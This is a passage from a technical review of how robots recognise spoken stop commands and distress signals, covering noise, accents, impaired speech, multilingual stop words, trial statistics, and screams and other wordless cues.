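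Transcription details that are harmless in other uses can cause a robot to miss a stop command. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a Doosan arm that responds to spoken Korean commands, including *meomchwo* ("stop"). Its software sends sound in one-second pieces to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model. If the pieces don't overlap, a command can be split between two of them. The software accepts a command only if its confidence score is above 0.9 and the text differs from the expected word by no more than two edits, such as a changed or missing letter. It recognised 94% of commands.

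The confidence rule makes sense for "start", because a robot should do nothing when it recognizes that word with low confidence. It has the wrong effect for "stop", because the arm keeps moving when confidence is low. A designer can correct this by giving "stop" a much lower threshold than the other commands, though this causes more false stops.

### A language model that interprets the speech

A keyword spotter can't react to "wait, my sleeve is caught", because the sentence contains none of the words it is set to detect. A language model might understand the sentence, but if it is also generating the robot's movements, it may not process new speech until it has finished its current step. It then has to infer that the speech calls for a halt.

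*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) deals with the first difficulty by running two copies of the same vision-language-action model on a humanoid robot, the Fourier GR2. The active copy carries out the current task while the standby copy listens. If someone asks a question, the standby copy answers it while the arm keeps working. If someone says "stop", the standby copy generates a marker that means "halt". The surrounding software then interrupts the active copy, breaks the loop in which it produces movements and sends the robot a final stop command.

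The model had to learn to use this marker. To create training examples, the team took recordings of ordinary tasks, inserted a user's "Stop!" at a random point and paired it with the correct response. In a separate test, the underlying model responded correctly to none of the emergency-stop instructions before this training and to all of them afterwards. A general-purpose model that can discuss what "stop" means may still need training to halt a robot.

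On the real robot, all 30 emergency stops succeeded. Liu and colleagues don't report how long the stops took. The closest figure is the average delay of the robot's spoken answers, which was 2.26 seconds over ten tests. A stop might well be quicker because it needs only the first few words of output.

In another 30 trials, users told the robot to switch to a different task, and it succeeded 28 times. In the two failures, the model treated the new instruction as conversation, so the robot replied but kept doing the original task. If the model made the same mistake with a stop command, the robot would say "okay" and keep moving. This didn't happen in the 30 trials with stop commands, but a remark that someone's sleeve is caught would be easier to mistake for conversation.

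Newer speech models give some idea of how fast this design could become. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, tested how well models that listen and talk at the same time stop talking when a user interrupts them. Ten models did so in 94.7% to 100% of cases. The four commercial models always stopped, taking 1.6 to 2.4 seconds on average, while the open ones took 1.0 to 5.2 seconds. These are times to stop talking, and a robot would need more time to brake.

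### When the network drops or the model is busy

The designs differ most when something else has already gone wrong.

| Design | Stops in the test | Delay | Network drops | Model is busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotter on the robot (Xiao and Cossovich) | 20 of 20 | 0.21 s (median) | Still works | Still works if it has its own processor |
| Online transcription with a word filter (Sangchai and colleagues) | 3 of 3, plus an unstated number of timed stops | 1.41 s (mean) | No text arrives, so the word has no effect | "Stop" waits its turn for transcription |
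| Language model (Liu and colleagues) | 30 of 30 | Not reported | No halt command if the model runs on a remote server | A single model may react late, while a standby copy can interrupt |

A lost connection is dangerous because the robot continues its task as normal, and a person finds out that it can't receive "stop" only when they need it to. A watchdog like the one on the Siemens work cell would halt the robot when the connection is lost, but every network dropout would then cause a false stop, giving the operator of an unreliable network a reason to switch the watchdog off. A detector on the robot also needs a watchdog, in case its program crashes, but that watchdog would interrupt the work much less often.

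VITA-E has some accidental protection against a lost connection, because the arm would soon run out of movements. A server runs both copies of the model and sends movements to the robot in batches of 16 steps. Each batch lasts 0.8 seconds if the robot carries out 20 steps per second, the rate at which the team recorded its training demonstrations. A planner that has already sent the arm a complete path doesn't provide this protection.

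The standby copy can also be busy. Liu and colleagues describe four patterns of interaction, but none covers a user saying "stop" while one copy is moving the arm and the other is answering. People near a talking robot may well do this.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses the hazards of a robot that helps to position patients for breast scans. It covers spoken stop requests that the robot fails to recognise and requests that it processes too late. For unrecognised requests, it recommends an audible or visible acknowledgement, regular self-tests and several ways to stop the robot, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the user interface. For late processing, it recommends a safety-rated channel with a fixed limit on the response time. The acknowledgement is useful because a patient who doesn't get one knows to shout again or reach for the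 button.

### Noise, and the robot's own motors

Engineers describe how far speech stands out from other sound by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech ÷ power of the noise)

At 0 decibels the speech and the noise are equally powerful. At −10 decibels the noise has ten times the power of the speech, and at −20 it has a hundred times.

Birch, Griffiths and Morgan (2021), in *Environmental effects on reliability and accuracy of MFCC based voice recognition*, found that an older recogniser could fail abruptly as noise increased. They recorded six people saying "up", "down", "left" and "right" about 30 centimetres from a microphone and mixed in noise from a robot, a drill, a workshop and another speaker. The program compared each word with the same person's earlier recordings. Over 15,000 runs, it identified 93.5% of words correctly when the workshop noise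 was below 61.2 decibels, but only 29.2% when it was louder, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four words. The loudest setting was 85 decibels, which the team took as the upper limit for workplace noise under UK law, so the recogniser failed at noise levels that a factory worker may encounter.

Neural networks perform much better, provided their training included the right noise. Lin and colleagues tested their network on noise from a drone that was not in its training data. In *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions*, Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues (2025) tested a smart speaker from the Russian technology company Yandex in a sound-isolated room. The table gives the percentage of words each system recognised. The tests used different words and scoring, so the drone and speaker columns are only roughly comparable.

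| SNR in decibels | Drone, trained on clean speech | Drone, trained on another drone's noise | Smart speaker, one microphone | Smart speaker, noise cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2 | 89.6 | – | – |
| −10 | 23.3 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 99.9 |
| −15 | 15.8 | 42.8 | 28.8 | 97.2 |
| −20 | – | – | 4.7 | 83.2 |

The drone network trained only on clean speech recognised 98% of words in silence. It was useless over rotor noise, because it classified every stretch of pure noise as a word. A supplier's accuracy figure from a quiet room is therefore almost no help in predicting how well a robot will recognise words at work.

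The smart speaker's noise cancelling compares the sound at several microphones and suppresses whatever comes from the direction of the noise. It worked very well in the laboratory, where one loudspeaker played the noise and there was little echo. On 40,000 keywords customers had spoken at home, the gain was small. With thresholds that allowed one false alarm in ten hours, the ordinary detector missed 7.5% of the keywords, the detector with noise cancelling alone 8.8%, and the best combination of the two 5.5%.

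Saladukha and colleagues attribute the poor result of noise cancelling alone to how it identifies noise. It treats sound from more than a second before the keyword as noise, so it may suppress the voice of a user who was already talking, such as someone shouting "no, no, wait, stop!"

A robot also makes noise, often right beside its microphones. Drone rotors are 20 to 60 decibels louder at the microphone than a person speaking a few metres away. According to *Open-Set Ego-Noise Separation for Legged-Robot Audition via Annotation-Free Adaptation and Pretrained-Model Transfer* (2026), each footstep of a walking robot makes a short burst of sound across a wide range of frequencies, which varies with the robot, its gait and the floor. New flooring could therefore disrupt the detector as well as the balance monitor that Sun and colleagues tested.

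By a rough calculation, moving more quietly would help a robot recognise a spoken "stop". Birch and colleagues measured an average voice at 68.5 decibels from 30 centimetres away. In the open, sound falls by 20 decibels when the distance grows tenfold, so the same voice would be 48.5 decibels at three metres. *Human-Centered Development of Guide Dog Robots* (2025) reports about 50 decibels for a four-legged Unitree Go1 walking with a specially quiet controller, nearly 10 decibels less than with the standard one. The signal-to-noise ratio would therefore be about −1.5 decibels with the quiet controller and −11 with the standard one. In the drone tests, a difference of that size went with a drop in network recognition from nine words in ten to seven. A microphone on the robot's body would probably pick up more motor noise than these figures assume.

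Changes in the robot's noise also reduce accuracy. Some of the versions that Lin and colleagues tested estimate the background noise from the previous two seconds of sound. When the drone's throttle changed just before a command, these versions lost 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy until the estimate caught up. People shout "stop" when a robot suddenly speeds up, which is when it would be least sensitive to the command.

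### Distance, echo and other voices

Indoors, sound also reaches the microphone after bouncing off the walls, so each part of a word overlaps with echoes of the part before it. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on transcription with newly recorded sentences and detailed simulations of 14 furnished rooms. The talkers were four metres from the microphone on average. Word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For the 15 leading systems, it averaged 4.4% close to the microphone. In the rooms, it averaged 10.1% with little noise and 41.3% with a signal-to-noise ratio between −2 and 6 decibels. It was another one to three percentage points higher when the talker walked about.

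Error rates for whole sentences don't directly give the rate of missed stops, because the filter needs only one word. But "stop" is short and begins with two quiet consonants, and Saini and colleagues note that noise hides quiet consonants first. If the transcriber writes "top", the filter won't detect the command.

Other people's voices mostly cause false stops. Lin and colleagues replayed recordings of ordinary speech from a loudspeaker near a flying drone, and every version of the detector fired more than 50 times an hour, most of them more than 100 times. Some of that speech contained real command words. The team recommends a wake word, which is sensible for "left" and "right", but a person whose hand is trapped won't say one before "stop". Training on overlapping speech and everyday sounds halved the rate for some versions. A robot that halted even 50 times an hour would still be unusable,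 and people triggering it on purpose could add more stops.

Someone talking over the command can also mask it. Birch and colleagues found that a second voice had no significant effect, but in their test it was at least 13 decibels quieter than the first. Two coworkers shouting different things at the same robot would be a harder case.

### Shouts and weak voices

Shouting raises the signal-to-noise ratio, but it also changes how the words sound. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), a benchmark of emotional and distant speech, found that all the transcription systems it tested struggled with shouts. In one comparison, the word error rate was 83% for shouted speech and 51% for speech that wasn't shouted. When the microphone was outside the speaker's room, the rates were 95% and 62%. The systems did best on neutral speech, which makes up most of their training material.

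A keyword spotter for emergency use should be trained on recordings of shouted commands. Laboratory tests generally leave out shouting. Lin and colleagues, for example, digitally added noise to calmly spoken words, although people raise and change their voices when they speak over real noise. We can't tell from such a test whether the extra loudness of a shout makes up for its unfamiliar sound.

A person who is winded or pinned may not be able to shout. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that four dictation systems left out 26% to 32% of whispered words. At least one of them lost most of these words in a step before recognition that decides whether a sound is speech. Making this step less strict reduced the missing words from 32.2% to 5.7%. Such filters save computing power and keep out noise, but a designer should loosen or remove them in the part of the system that listens for "stop".

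Moving the microphone may help more than improving the network. A headset microphone within 30 centimetres of the mouth gains about 20 decibels over one three metres away. In the drone tests, an increase of that size, from −10 to 10 decibels, raised accuracy from 70% to 95%. Headsets work for trained operators, but visitors and passers-by won't be wearing them.

### How many trials would show that a stop works

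Twenty stops out of 20 sounds conclusive, but it is compatible with a detector that often fails. If a detector misses a share p of commands, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n when n is large

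| Trials without a miss | Miss rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 3 (the detections of "Stop" that Sangchai and colleagues list) | 63% |
| 20 (Xiao and Cossovich) | 14% |
| 30 (Liu and colleagues) | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

To show that a detector misses fewer than one command in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 trials without a miss, or about 4,700 in total if one miss occurs. At one trial every ten seconds, 3,000 trials take a little over eight hours. The detector can be tested on recordings without a robot, and only the path from the detector to the motors needs testing on the robot.

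The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use, which is harder to achieve. Twenty stops by one person in one quiet room are closer to one trial repeated 20 times than to 20 independent trials. A detector could pass 3,000 such trials and still fail near a noisy compressor, or with a speaker whose accent or language was missing from its training data. A team would ideally run many trials for each important combination of noise, distance and type of voice.

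Repeating the word helps less than one might hope. At 0 decibels, with one false alarm per hour allowed, one of the better detectors that Lin and colleagues tested caught 85.5% of commands and so missed about one in seven. A second shout has the same voice, distance and noise as the first, so whatever made the detector miss the first is likely to make it miss the second. Three shouts in a row would therefore probably all fail more often than the 0.3% of the time expected if misses were independent. Each repetition also takes most of a second.

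### Why the failure rate per hour leaves out recognition

Suppose that people near a robot need a spoken stop once a day and that the detector misses 1% of them. That makes 0.01 missed stops in 24 hours:

0.01 ÷ 24 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

Performance level c, one grade below d, allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours. The detector's rate is about 140 times that limit. The earlier estimate assumed that people would need the stop once a year and gave a rate 365 times lower for the same detector, so the result depends as much on how often people need the stop as on how well the detector works.

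If a stop is needed once a day, the detector could miss no more than about one command in 14,000 and still stay within the level c figure. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 42,000 trials without a miss. None of the detectors in these noise tests comes close. Even the smart speaker's best version missed 5.5% of real users' keywords, about 760 times the allowed rate.

This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because PFHd measures only equipment faults. Failing to recognise a hoarse voice over a running compressor isn't an equipment fault, so a manufacturer could truthfully state an excellent PFHd for a stop that misses one shout in seven.

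Recognition therefore needs a separate figure, and a miss rate alone isn't enough, because accepting more false stops can lower it. A useful specification would include the miss rate, the false-stop rate, a time limit and the test conditions. For example, it might require the robot to come to a standstill within half a second of the end of the word in at least 999 of 1,000 cases, for shouted and ordinary voices up to three metres away in 80 decibels of factory noise, with no more than one false stop a week.

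## Stop commands across languages and speakers

A specification that covers only the word "stop" does not cover a visitor who may shout "arrête". A factory can train all its workers to shout the same word, but people around a robot in a railway station or hospital lobby have had no such training, and in danger they will probably shout in their first language.

### What each extra word costs

A French speaker may shout "arrête", an Italian "basta", a German "halt" and a Mandarin speaker 停 (*tíng*). A keyword spotter has to be trained on each of these words separately. Short words give it less sound to analyze. *Tíng* has one syllable, compared with five in the Russian *ostanovites*. Many languages have borrowed "stop", and drivers in much of the world know it from road signs, but someone who understands the word won't necessarily shout it.

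Some stop words are also everyday words. In Spanish, *para* means both "stop" and "for", so a robot that listened for it would halt during almost any Spanish conversation. Southern Germans use *halt* as a filler, much as English speakers use "just". Other stop words sound like everyday words. In Mandarin, *tíng* ("stop") differs from *tīng* ("listen") only in tone. "Basta" differs from "pasta" by one consonant, so a robot in a restaurant might confuse them. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, prepared for such confusions when they built a detector for the Spanish wake phrase "OK Aura". Their recordings include phrases the detector has to ignore, such as "Hola Laura" ("Hello, Laura") and a remark about hockey.

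The false stops from each word add up. If each word causes one per 100 hours, a list of twenty causes:

20 × 1/100 = 0.2 false stops per hour, or one every five hours

A robot that runs day and night would halt needlessly about five times a day. Whether people would put up with this depends partly on how often they really need the stop. *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2025), a study of detecting keywords in brain signals, gives a formula that works for any keyword detector:

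false alarms per hour = R × λ × (1/P − 1)

If a detector catches 99% of genuine stop commands but also triggers 0.2 false stops per hour, the share of its stops that are genuine depends on how often people use it. With one genuine command a day, only 17% of stops would be genuine, and staff might soon restart the robot without looking. With two an hour, the rate that the study assumes for assistive devices, 91% would be genuine.

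Rare stop words are the hardest to justify adding. Suppose a robot gets one genuine stop command a day, and people use a certain word in one of every 200. Over 200 days, adding that word would catch about one extra command and cause 48 false stops. That may be acceptable if a false stop delays the robot by a few seconds, but not if it leaves a patient hanging in a lift.

Developers often have too little test audio to know a stop word's false-stop rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, they need about 300 hours of speech without a false alarm. *MFA-KWS* (2025) tested a detector for 20 keywords on two sets of recordings, each with about three hours of speech for counting false alarms. Even if the detector had no false alarms in three hours, its rate could still be one per hour. Another test in the paper used 97 hours, which could at best show that the rate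 was below about one per 32 hours.

### Languages and accents

Most recent studies measure word error rates for whole sentences. These rates show which speakers are at greater risk of having a "stop" missed, but not how often a detector would miss it.

Whisper, the transcription model in the Korean-speaking Doosan arm, covers 99 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced an open recogniser for more than 1,600, which beat Whisper's largest version in 65 of 81 languages. Speech recognisers can still be useless for languages with little training data. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026), five Whisper models had word error rates of 107% to 123% on Bambara, a language of Mali. A rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. The leading specialised system had an error rate of 47.5%.

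*LoASR-Bench* (2026), which covers 25 languages with few recordings, found that models often misidentified the language or confused its script. If the transcriber writes "ting", a filter that searches for 停 won't react. Accuracy also varies among better-supported languages. In *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), a test on recordings of several speakers in six languages, every model did markedly worse on Thai. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) found that language models respond most strongly to stop phrases in their main training language, which is a further weakness in robots that let such a model decide whether to stop.

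Error rates also differ among speakers of one language. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on about 43,000 English recordings. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) used commands that 83 older adults had read to Amazon's Alexa. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on people with dysarthria, slurred or slow speech caused by poor control of the speech muscles. For young children, the review *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports results from head-mounted cameras in American homes.

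| Speakers | Word error rate | Comparison group | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian accent (Whisper-large-v3) | 19.0% | Canadian accent | 3.6% |
| Indian accent (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | 7.8% | Canadian accent | 4.6% |
| Black US speakers (Qwen3-ASR-1.7B) | 8.5% | White US speakers | 2.8% |
| Older adults with dementia (two Whisper models) | 32% | Older adults with normal cognition | 12% |
| Young children at home | 21–111% | Adults at home | 30–37% |
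| Moderately slurred speech (eight systems) | 18–32% | Mildly slurred speech | 1–8% |
| Severely slurred speech (eight systems) | 52–69% | Mildly slurred speech | 1–8% |

In 2020, researchers reported that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. Black speakers still had the highest error rate with all nine models in the newer tests. Everyone in that dataset read the same sentences, so differences in wording can't explain the gap.

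Whisper's result for Indian accents probably overstates the danger of a missed stop, because half of the errors were words that nobody had said, and an invented word doesn't necessarily hide a real "stop". Without the invented words, the error rates would be about 9.4% for Indian accents and 3.1% for Canadian ones, which is still a threefold difference. Some inventions were worse, though. In one recording, Whisper replaced the sentence with an endless "the 1st day of the 1st day of", which would hide a spoken "stop".

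Testing in quiet conditions can also hide part of the gap between accents. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise at a tenth of the speech's power, Qwen3's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian accents.

### Children and people with impaired speech

Much of the difficulty with children comes from the training data. In *KIRA* (2026), a project on reading tests, Whisper-large-v3 got 38% of children's words wrong, and the best of seven unadapted models got 14% wrong. Further training on children's speech reduced that model's rate to 9%. The youngest children also benefit from such training but remain the worst understood. Among the Bambara-speaking pupils in *Building an ASR Solution for Training and Assessing Children's Reading* (2026), it cut the error rate for under-tens from 56% to 29%. A good keyword spotter might miss children's commands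 far less often than these figures suggest. Developers would have to test it on children to find out, but the test set for "OK Aura" had no speakers under 21.

Disability often adds to the effect of age on speech recognition. According to *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026), up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy have dysarthria. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found higher error rates for children with more severe signs of autism, both below and above the age of eight.

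Speech recognition can worsen suddenly as slurring becomes more severe. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) used 11,218 recordings rated for severity from 1 to 5, and every model's accuracy fell most between levels 2 and 3. Someone with a progressive disease could therefore lose a working voice stop after a fairly small change in their speech, so carers should retest it regularly. Group averages are also a poor guide for individuals. Among the four severely affected speakers in Alsayegh and Masood's test, average error rates ranged from 49% to 78%. The researchers excluded utterances of one or two words, giving "stop" as an example.

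Dementia affects both how people speak and how they use the device. Cohn and colleagues found that quieter speech led to more errors, and that people with dementia did worst on commands that control devices, such as "Alexa, pause". Two participants had so much trouble with the wake word that the researchers had to exclude them from the accuracy figures, so the 32% leaves out some of the people for whom the system worked least well. The researchers recommend also offering a physical or on-screen button.

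### A short list of words, or any shout

The obvious solution for a public place is a short multilingual list of stop words, for which the operator can choose the languages most common there and leave out words like *para*. Training takes the most work. The "OK Aura" dataset has 546 speakers for a single phrase, so twenty words on the same scale would need almost 11,000 people if each recorded only one. Few recordings of command words exist for many languages, so projects such as *Hello Afrika* (2025), which collects them in Kinyarwanda, have to start from scratch.

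Better training can make a detector fairer without more speakers. López and colleagues altered the frequencies in their recordings and trained a small detector to imitate a much larger model. One of their methods reduced the gap between age groups by 84% and the gaps by sex and accent by about 40%. The training didn't use anyone's age, sex or accent, which also helps privacy. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test included only 47 speakers.

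A detector for shouted speech wouldn't need to recognize words. In the recordings for *BERSting at the Screams*, shouts had a higher pitch than ordinary speech at every distance from the phone, and two listeners largely agreed on which clips were shouts. It is plausible that a shout detector would work in any language, but this is unproven, since the study didn't test an automatic one and all 98 actors spoke English. The detector would also stop the robot when a parent called a child across the hall, and it would miss anyone too weak to shout. It might be better used to lower the detection threshold for stop words whenever somebody shouts.

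### An international signal

Aviation and lifting work have standard stop signals, but the signals differ. An aircraft marshaller orders an emergency stop by abruptly raising both arms and crossing the wands overhead. Under US crane rules, the signaller stretches both arms out sideways, palms down, and swings them back and forth. The EU's directive on safety signs prescribes both arms raised with the palms facing forward. A robot could learn to recognise all three signals, but a person with a trapped arm can't make any of them, and the robot can see them only if a camera is pointed at the person.

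Spoken codes also differ. An air traffic controller aborts a take-off by saying "stop immediately" twice. In the EU directive, "stop" ends a movement and "danger" calls for an emergency stop. Such codes work because their users have trained together, and both the US and EU rules for lifting require them to know the language in use. A robot maker could teach staff a signal in the same way, but passers-by would not have learned it and would still shout whatever came to mind.

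### A personal stop word

A care robot serves only a few people, so its speech recognizer can be trained on their voices. Condado and Lobo (2026), in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, adapted Whisper to Condado's own speech, which is affected by cerebral palsy. He recorded 765 passages, 3 hours and 22 minutes in all, and the error rate on new sentences fell from 30% to 12%. The training ran on a desktop computer, so the recordings, which reveal a health condition, never had to leave his control.

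Many patients couldn't read aloud for three hours to train a recogniser, but a single stop word should need far fewer recordings. Condado and Lobo cite earlier research in which small-vocabulary recognisers trained on one speaker outperformed general ones for people with severe dysarthria. The command could be any sound, not just a real word, that the person can make reliably even when frightened.

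The robot should accept this sound in addition to the ordinary stop words and shouldn't limit it to one voice. In *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026), one system attributed the wake word and the command after it to different people in 24% of genuine requests. A robot that relied on such a check before stopping could reject a command from its own user.

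### A button for people who do not speak

None of these speech detectors helps someone who makes no sound. A stop button on the wrist or wheelchair works in every language, needs no recordings and keeps no data. But its battery can run down, the user may leave it on the bedside table, or a sleeve may press it by accident. With a held button, the robot moves only while the user presses it, so it stops if they let go or faint. But holding a button is tiring, and a muscle spasm can keep the hand closed. Some industrial handles therefore have three positions and stop the machine if the user either lets go or squeezes hard.

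People who can't use their hands may be able to use a head switch, a breath-operated tube, or muscle signals. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), users steer a home robot with muscle signals, but they turn this control on and off with voice commands recognized by Whisper. A user who can't speak would need another way to turn it on and off.

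| Remedy | Training | Privacy | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short multilingual list | Many speakers for each word | Microphone always on, though sound can stay on the robot | Rise with each word |
| Shout detector | Shouts in many languages | Same as for the list | Frequent in lively places |
| International signal | Staff must learn it | A gesture needs a camera | Few if the signal is unusual |
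| Personal stop word | Recordings from each user | Stores a voice that may reveal an illness | Few if the sound is unusual |
| Worn or held button | A short demonstration | No recording | Accidental presses, dropped buttons, lost radio contact |

For a care robot, the best combination is probably a button or switch that suits the user, a personal sound if the user can make one, and a few ordinary stop words for everyone else. In a station, nobody will be wearing a button, so the robot needs a multilingual list of stop words and large buttons on its body.

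### "Don't stop" and "the bus stop"

A keyword spotter will halt the robot when someone says "don't stop" or "where is the bus stop?", because both contain the sound it is set to detect. In both phrases, the words that show "stop" isn't a command come before it, so software that keeps the last second of speech could ignore these phrases without adding delay. But a rule that ignores "stop" after "don't" would also keep the robot from stopping if a frightened person shouted "Don't! Stop!"

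Some other languages put the negation after "stop". French speakers usually shorten "don't stop" to *arrête pas*, and in Turkish *dur* means "stop" and *durma* means "don't stop". A detector would have to wait perhaps 0.2 seconds to check for a negation, which would roughly double VoiceGuard's delay.

A language model could judge the whole sentence, but existing filters are far too unreliable to override a stop command. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) added a second check to a voice assistant and tested it on cases the original system had got wrong. The check accepted 70% of the genuine requests and blocked 40% of the unintended activations. These cases were deliberately hard, but a robot that ignored 30% of genuine stop commands in similarly hard cases would be dangerous.

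Air traffic controllers say "take-off" only to give or cancel a take-off clearance, and otherwise say "departure", so that an incidental mention isn't mistaken for a clearance. Hospital staff could perhaps learn to say "stop" near a robot only as a command, but travellers at a bus station couldn't. A robot there could respond only to a loud "stop", since people rarely shout "bus stop". A care robot should also respond to a quiet "stop", because its user may only be able to whisper. It should halt on every "stop", including the one in "don't stop", as long as its designers have made halting safe.

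## Distress signals that are not commands

Someone whose hand is caught in a robot may scream before they can say a word. A distress signal like this shows that a person is afraid or in pain but, unlike the command "stop", not what the robot should do. The same scream could come from a worker the robot is crushing, someone across the room who has dropped a pan on their foot, or a patient who is slipping out of the robot's arms and needs it to hold on.

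### Kinds of signal and how a robot could sense them

| Signal | Examples | Sensor | Harmless causes of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Scream, cry, groan | Microphone | Play, television, physical effort |
| Movement | Flinch, raised arms, pushing away | Camera with posture-tracking software | Stretching, reaching, dancing |
| Contact force | A shove or a sudden pull | Force sensors in the joints, pressure-sensitive skin | Leaning on the robot, guiding it by hand |
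| Body measurements | Wide pupils, fast pulse, sweating | Eye tracker, wristband | Dim light, exercise, concentration |

People who speak different languages sort wordless sounds in much the same way. In *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, speakers of English, Swedish and Russian classified 132 recordings, and laughing, crying, screaming and moaning stood out as the clearest types. *Rough is salient* (Arnal and Gonçalves, 2025) distinguishes screams, which warn others of immediate danger, from cries, which often signal distress or need. A robot working close to someone should therefore react faster to a scream than to crying, which may have nothing to do with the robot.

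Software can estimate a person's posture from camera images. The fall detector tested in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) tracks 18 points on the body with a ceiling camera that takes five pictures a second. That may be enough to detect a fall, but a flinch can be over in a few tenths of a second and appear in only one or two pictures. A startled person may also jerk into the robot's path, and *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) treats such involuntary movements as a hazard that robots should avoid.

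A robot arm with force sensors can detect when someone pushes it away, but people also push robots to guide them. If Doosan's "nudge" function is on, a frightened worker who shoves the arm away after a protective stop could set it moving again.

Body measurements are the hardest to interpret. In *CALM* (2026), participants pressed a mouse button when they wanted an approaching robot to stop, while the researchers measured their pupil size. The researchers took peak pupil size as a sign of arousal or mental effort, so a wide pupil could mean only that someone was thinking hard. The button stopped the robot, and the researchers used the pupil measurements only for analysis. A passer-by is also unlikely to be wearing a wristband that sends their pulse to the robot.

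### What makes a scream sound alarming

Screams are often loud and high-pitched, but so are many other sounds. In 2015, Luc Arnal, David Poeppel and colleagues identified *roughness*, a rapid flutter in loudness or pitch, as a more distinctive property. According to the Max Planck Society's *Scream if you have to*, normal speech fluctuates 4 or 5 times a second. Screams fluctuate 30 to 150 times a second, which is too fast for the ear to follow, so listeners hear a harsh, unpleasant sound.

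The researchers recorded volunteers and found that screams were rough, as were screamed sentences such as "It's right behind you!", but a meaningless "aah" and normally spoken sentences were not. The rougher a sound was, the more alarming other listeners found it. A roughness detector might therefore pick up screamed words in any language. It would also pick up sirens, fire alarms and medical equipment alerts, which Arnal and Gonçalves list as rough sounds, so it would be difficult to use in a hospital.

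Roughness doesn't reliably separate fear from other strong feelings either. Frühholz, Dietziker and colleagues (2021), in *Neurocognitive processing efficiency for discriminating human non-alarm rather than alarm scream calls*, had 12 people act out screams of pleasure, sadness, joy, pain, anger and fear. Rapid fluctuations, concentrated around 60 and 160 times a second, marked the screams of pleasure and sadness as well as the alarming screams of pain, anger and fear. The strength of these fluctuations explained about 40% of the variation in how alarming 23 listeners found the screams.

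Frühholz and colleagues trained a classifier on 88 acoustic features, including pitch, and it identified the type of scream correctly 79.8% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. It would probably do worse on a factory floor, because they trained and tested it on acted screams in clean recordings.

### Joy mistaken for fear

People often can't tell a happy scream from a frightened one without seeing what is going on. In *The emotional canvas of human screams* (Engelberg, Schwartz and Gouzoules, 2021), 182 listeners rated 30 screams from 1 to 5 for each of six emotions. They rated the 11 screams from happy situations much higher for fear than for happiness. The scream they rated happiest came from someone in a painful situation.

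Pitch may explain part of the confusion, because listeners heard more fear in higher screams and the happy screams were the highest. They averaged about 2,200 hertz, compared with 1,400 for the fearful ones. Roughness made a scream sound angrier or more pained but had no significant effect on how fearful it seemed.

Frühholz and colleagues got a different result. Their listeners recognised joyful screams faster than screams of fear, pain or anger, and more accurately than those of pain or anger. But these listeners had to pick one of seven labels, and the researchers had chosen screams that people had recognised about equally well beforehand. Engelberg and colleagues took their screams from films, television, advertisements, online videos and sound libraries, which is closer to the mixture a household robot would hear. It would be unsafe for a robot without a camera to treat a scream as happy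 because it sounds happy.

### Recognising distress across cultures

Unlike the word "stop", a scream doesn't require listeners to share a language with the person screaming. They also need to hear very little of it. Pell, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Speak or shout*, played longer and longer parts of recordings to Chinese and Arab listeners. On average, the listeners settled on an emotion after 0.42 seconds of a wordless sound, but needed 0.77 seconds to judge it from the tone of voice in their own language. The wordless sounds came from French Canadian, Portuguese and British speakers.

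People often misidentify distress sounds, though. Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations*, asked Swedish listeners to identify the emotions in wordless vocal sounds made by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The listeners identified fear 57% of the time and distress or pain 33% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. They often mistook distress for fear or sadness. Confusing pain with fear would matter little for a robot that should react to both. But the listeners judged positive emotions in a separate experiment, so these figures don't show how often they would have mistaken fear for joy.

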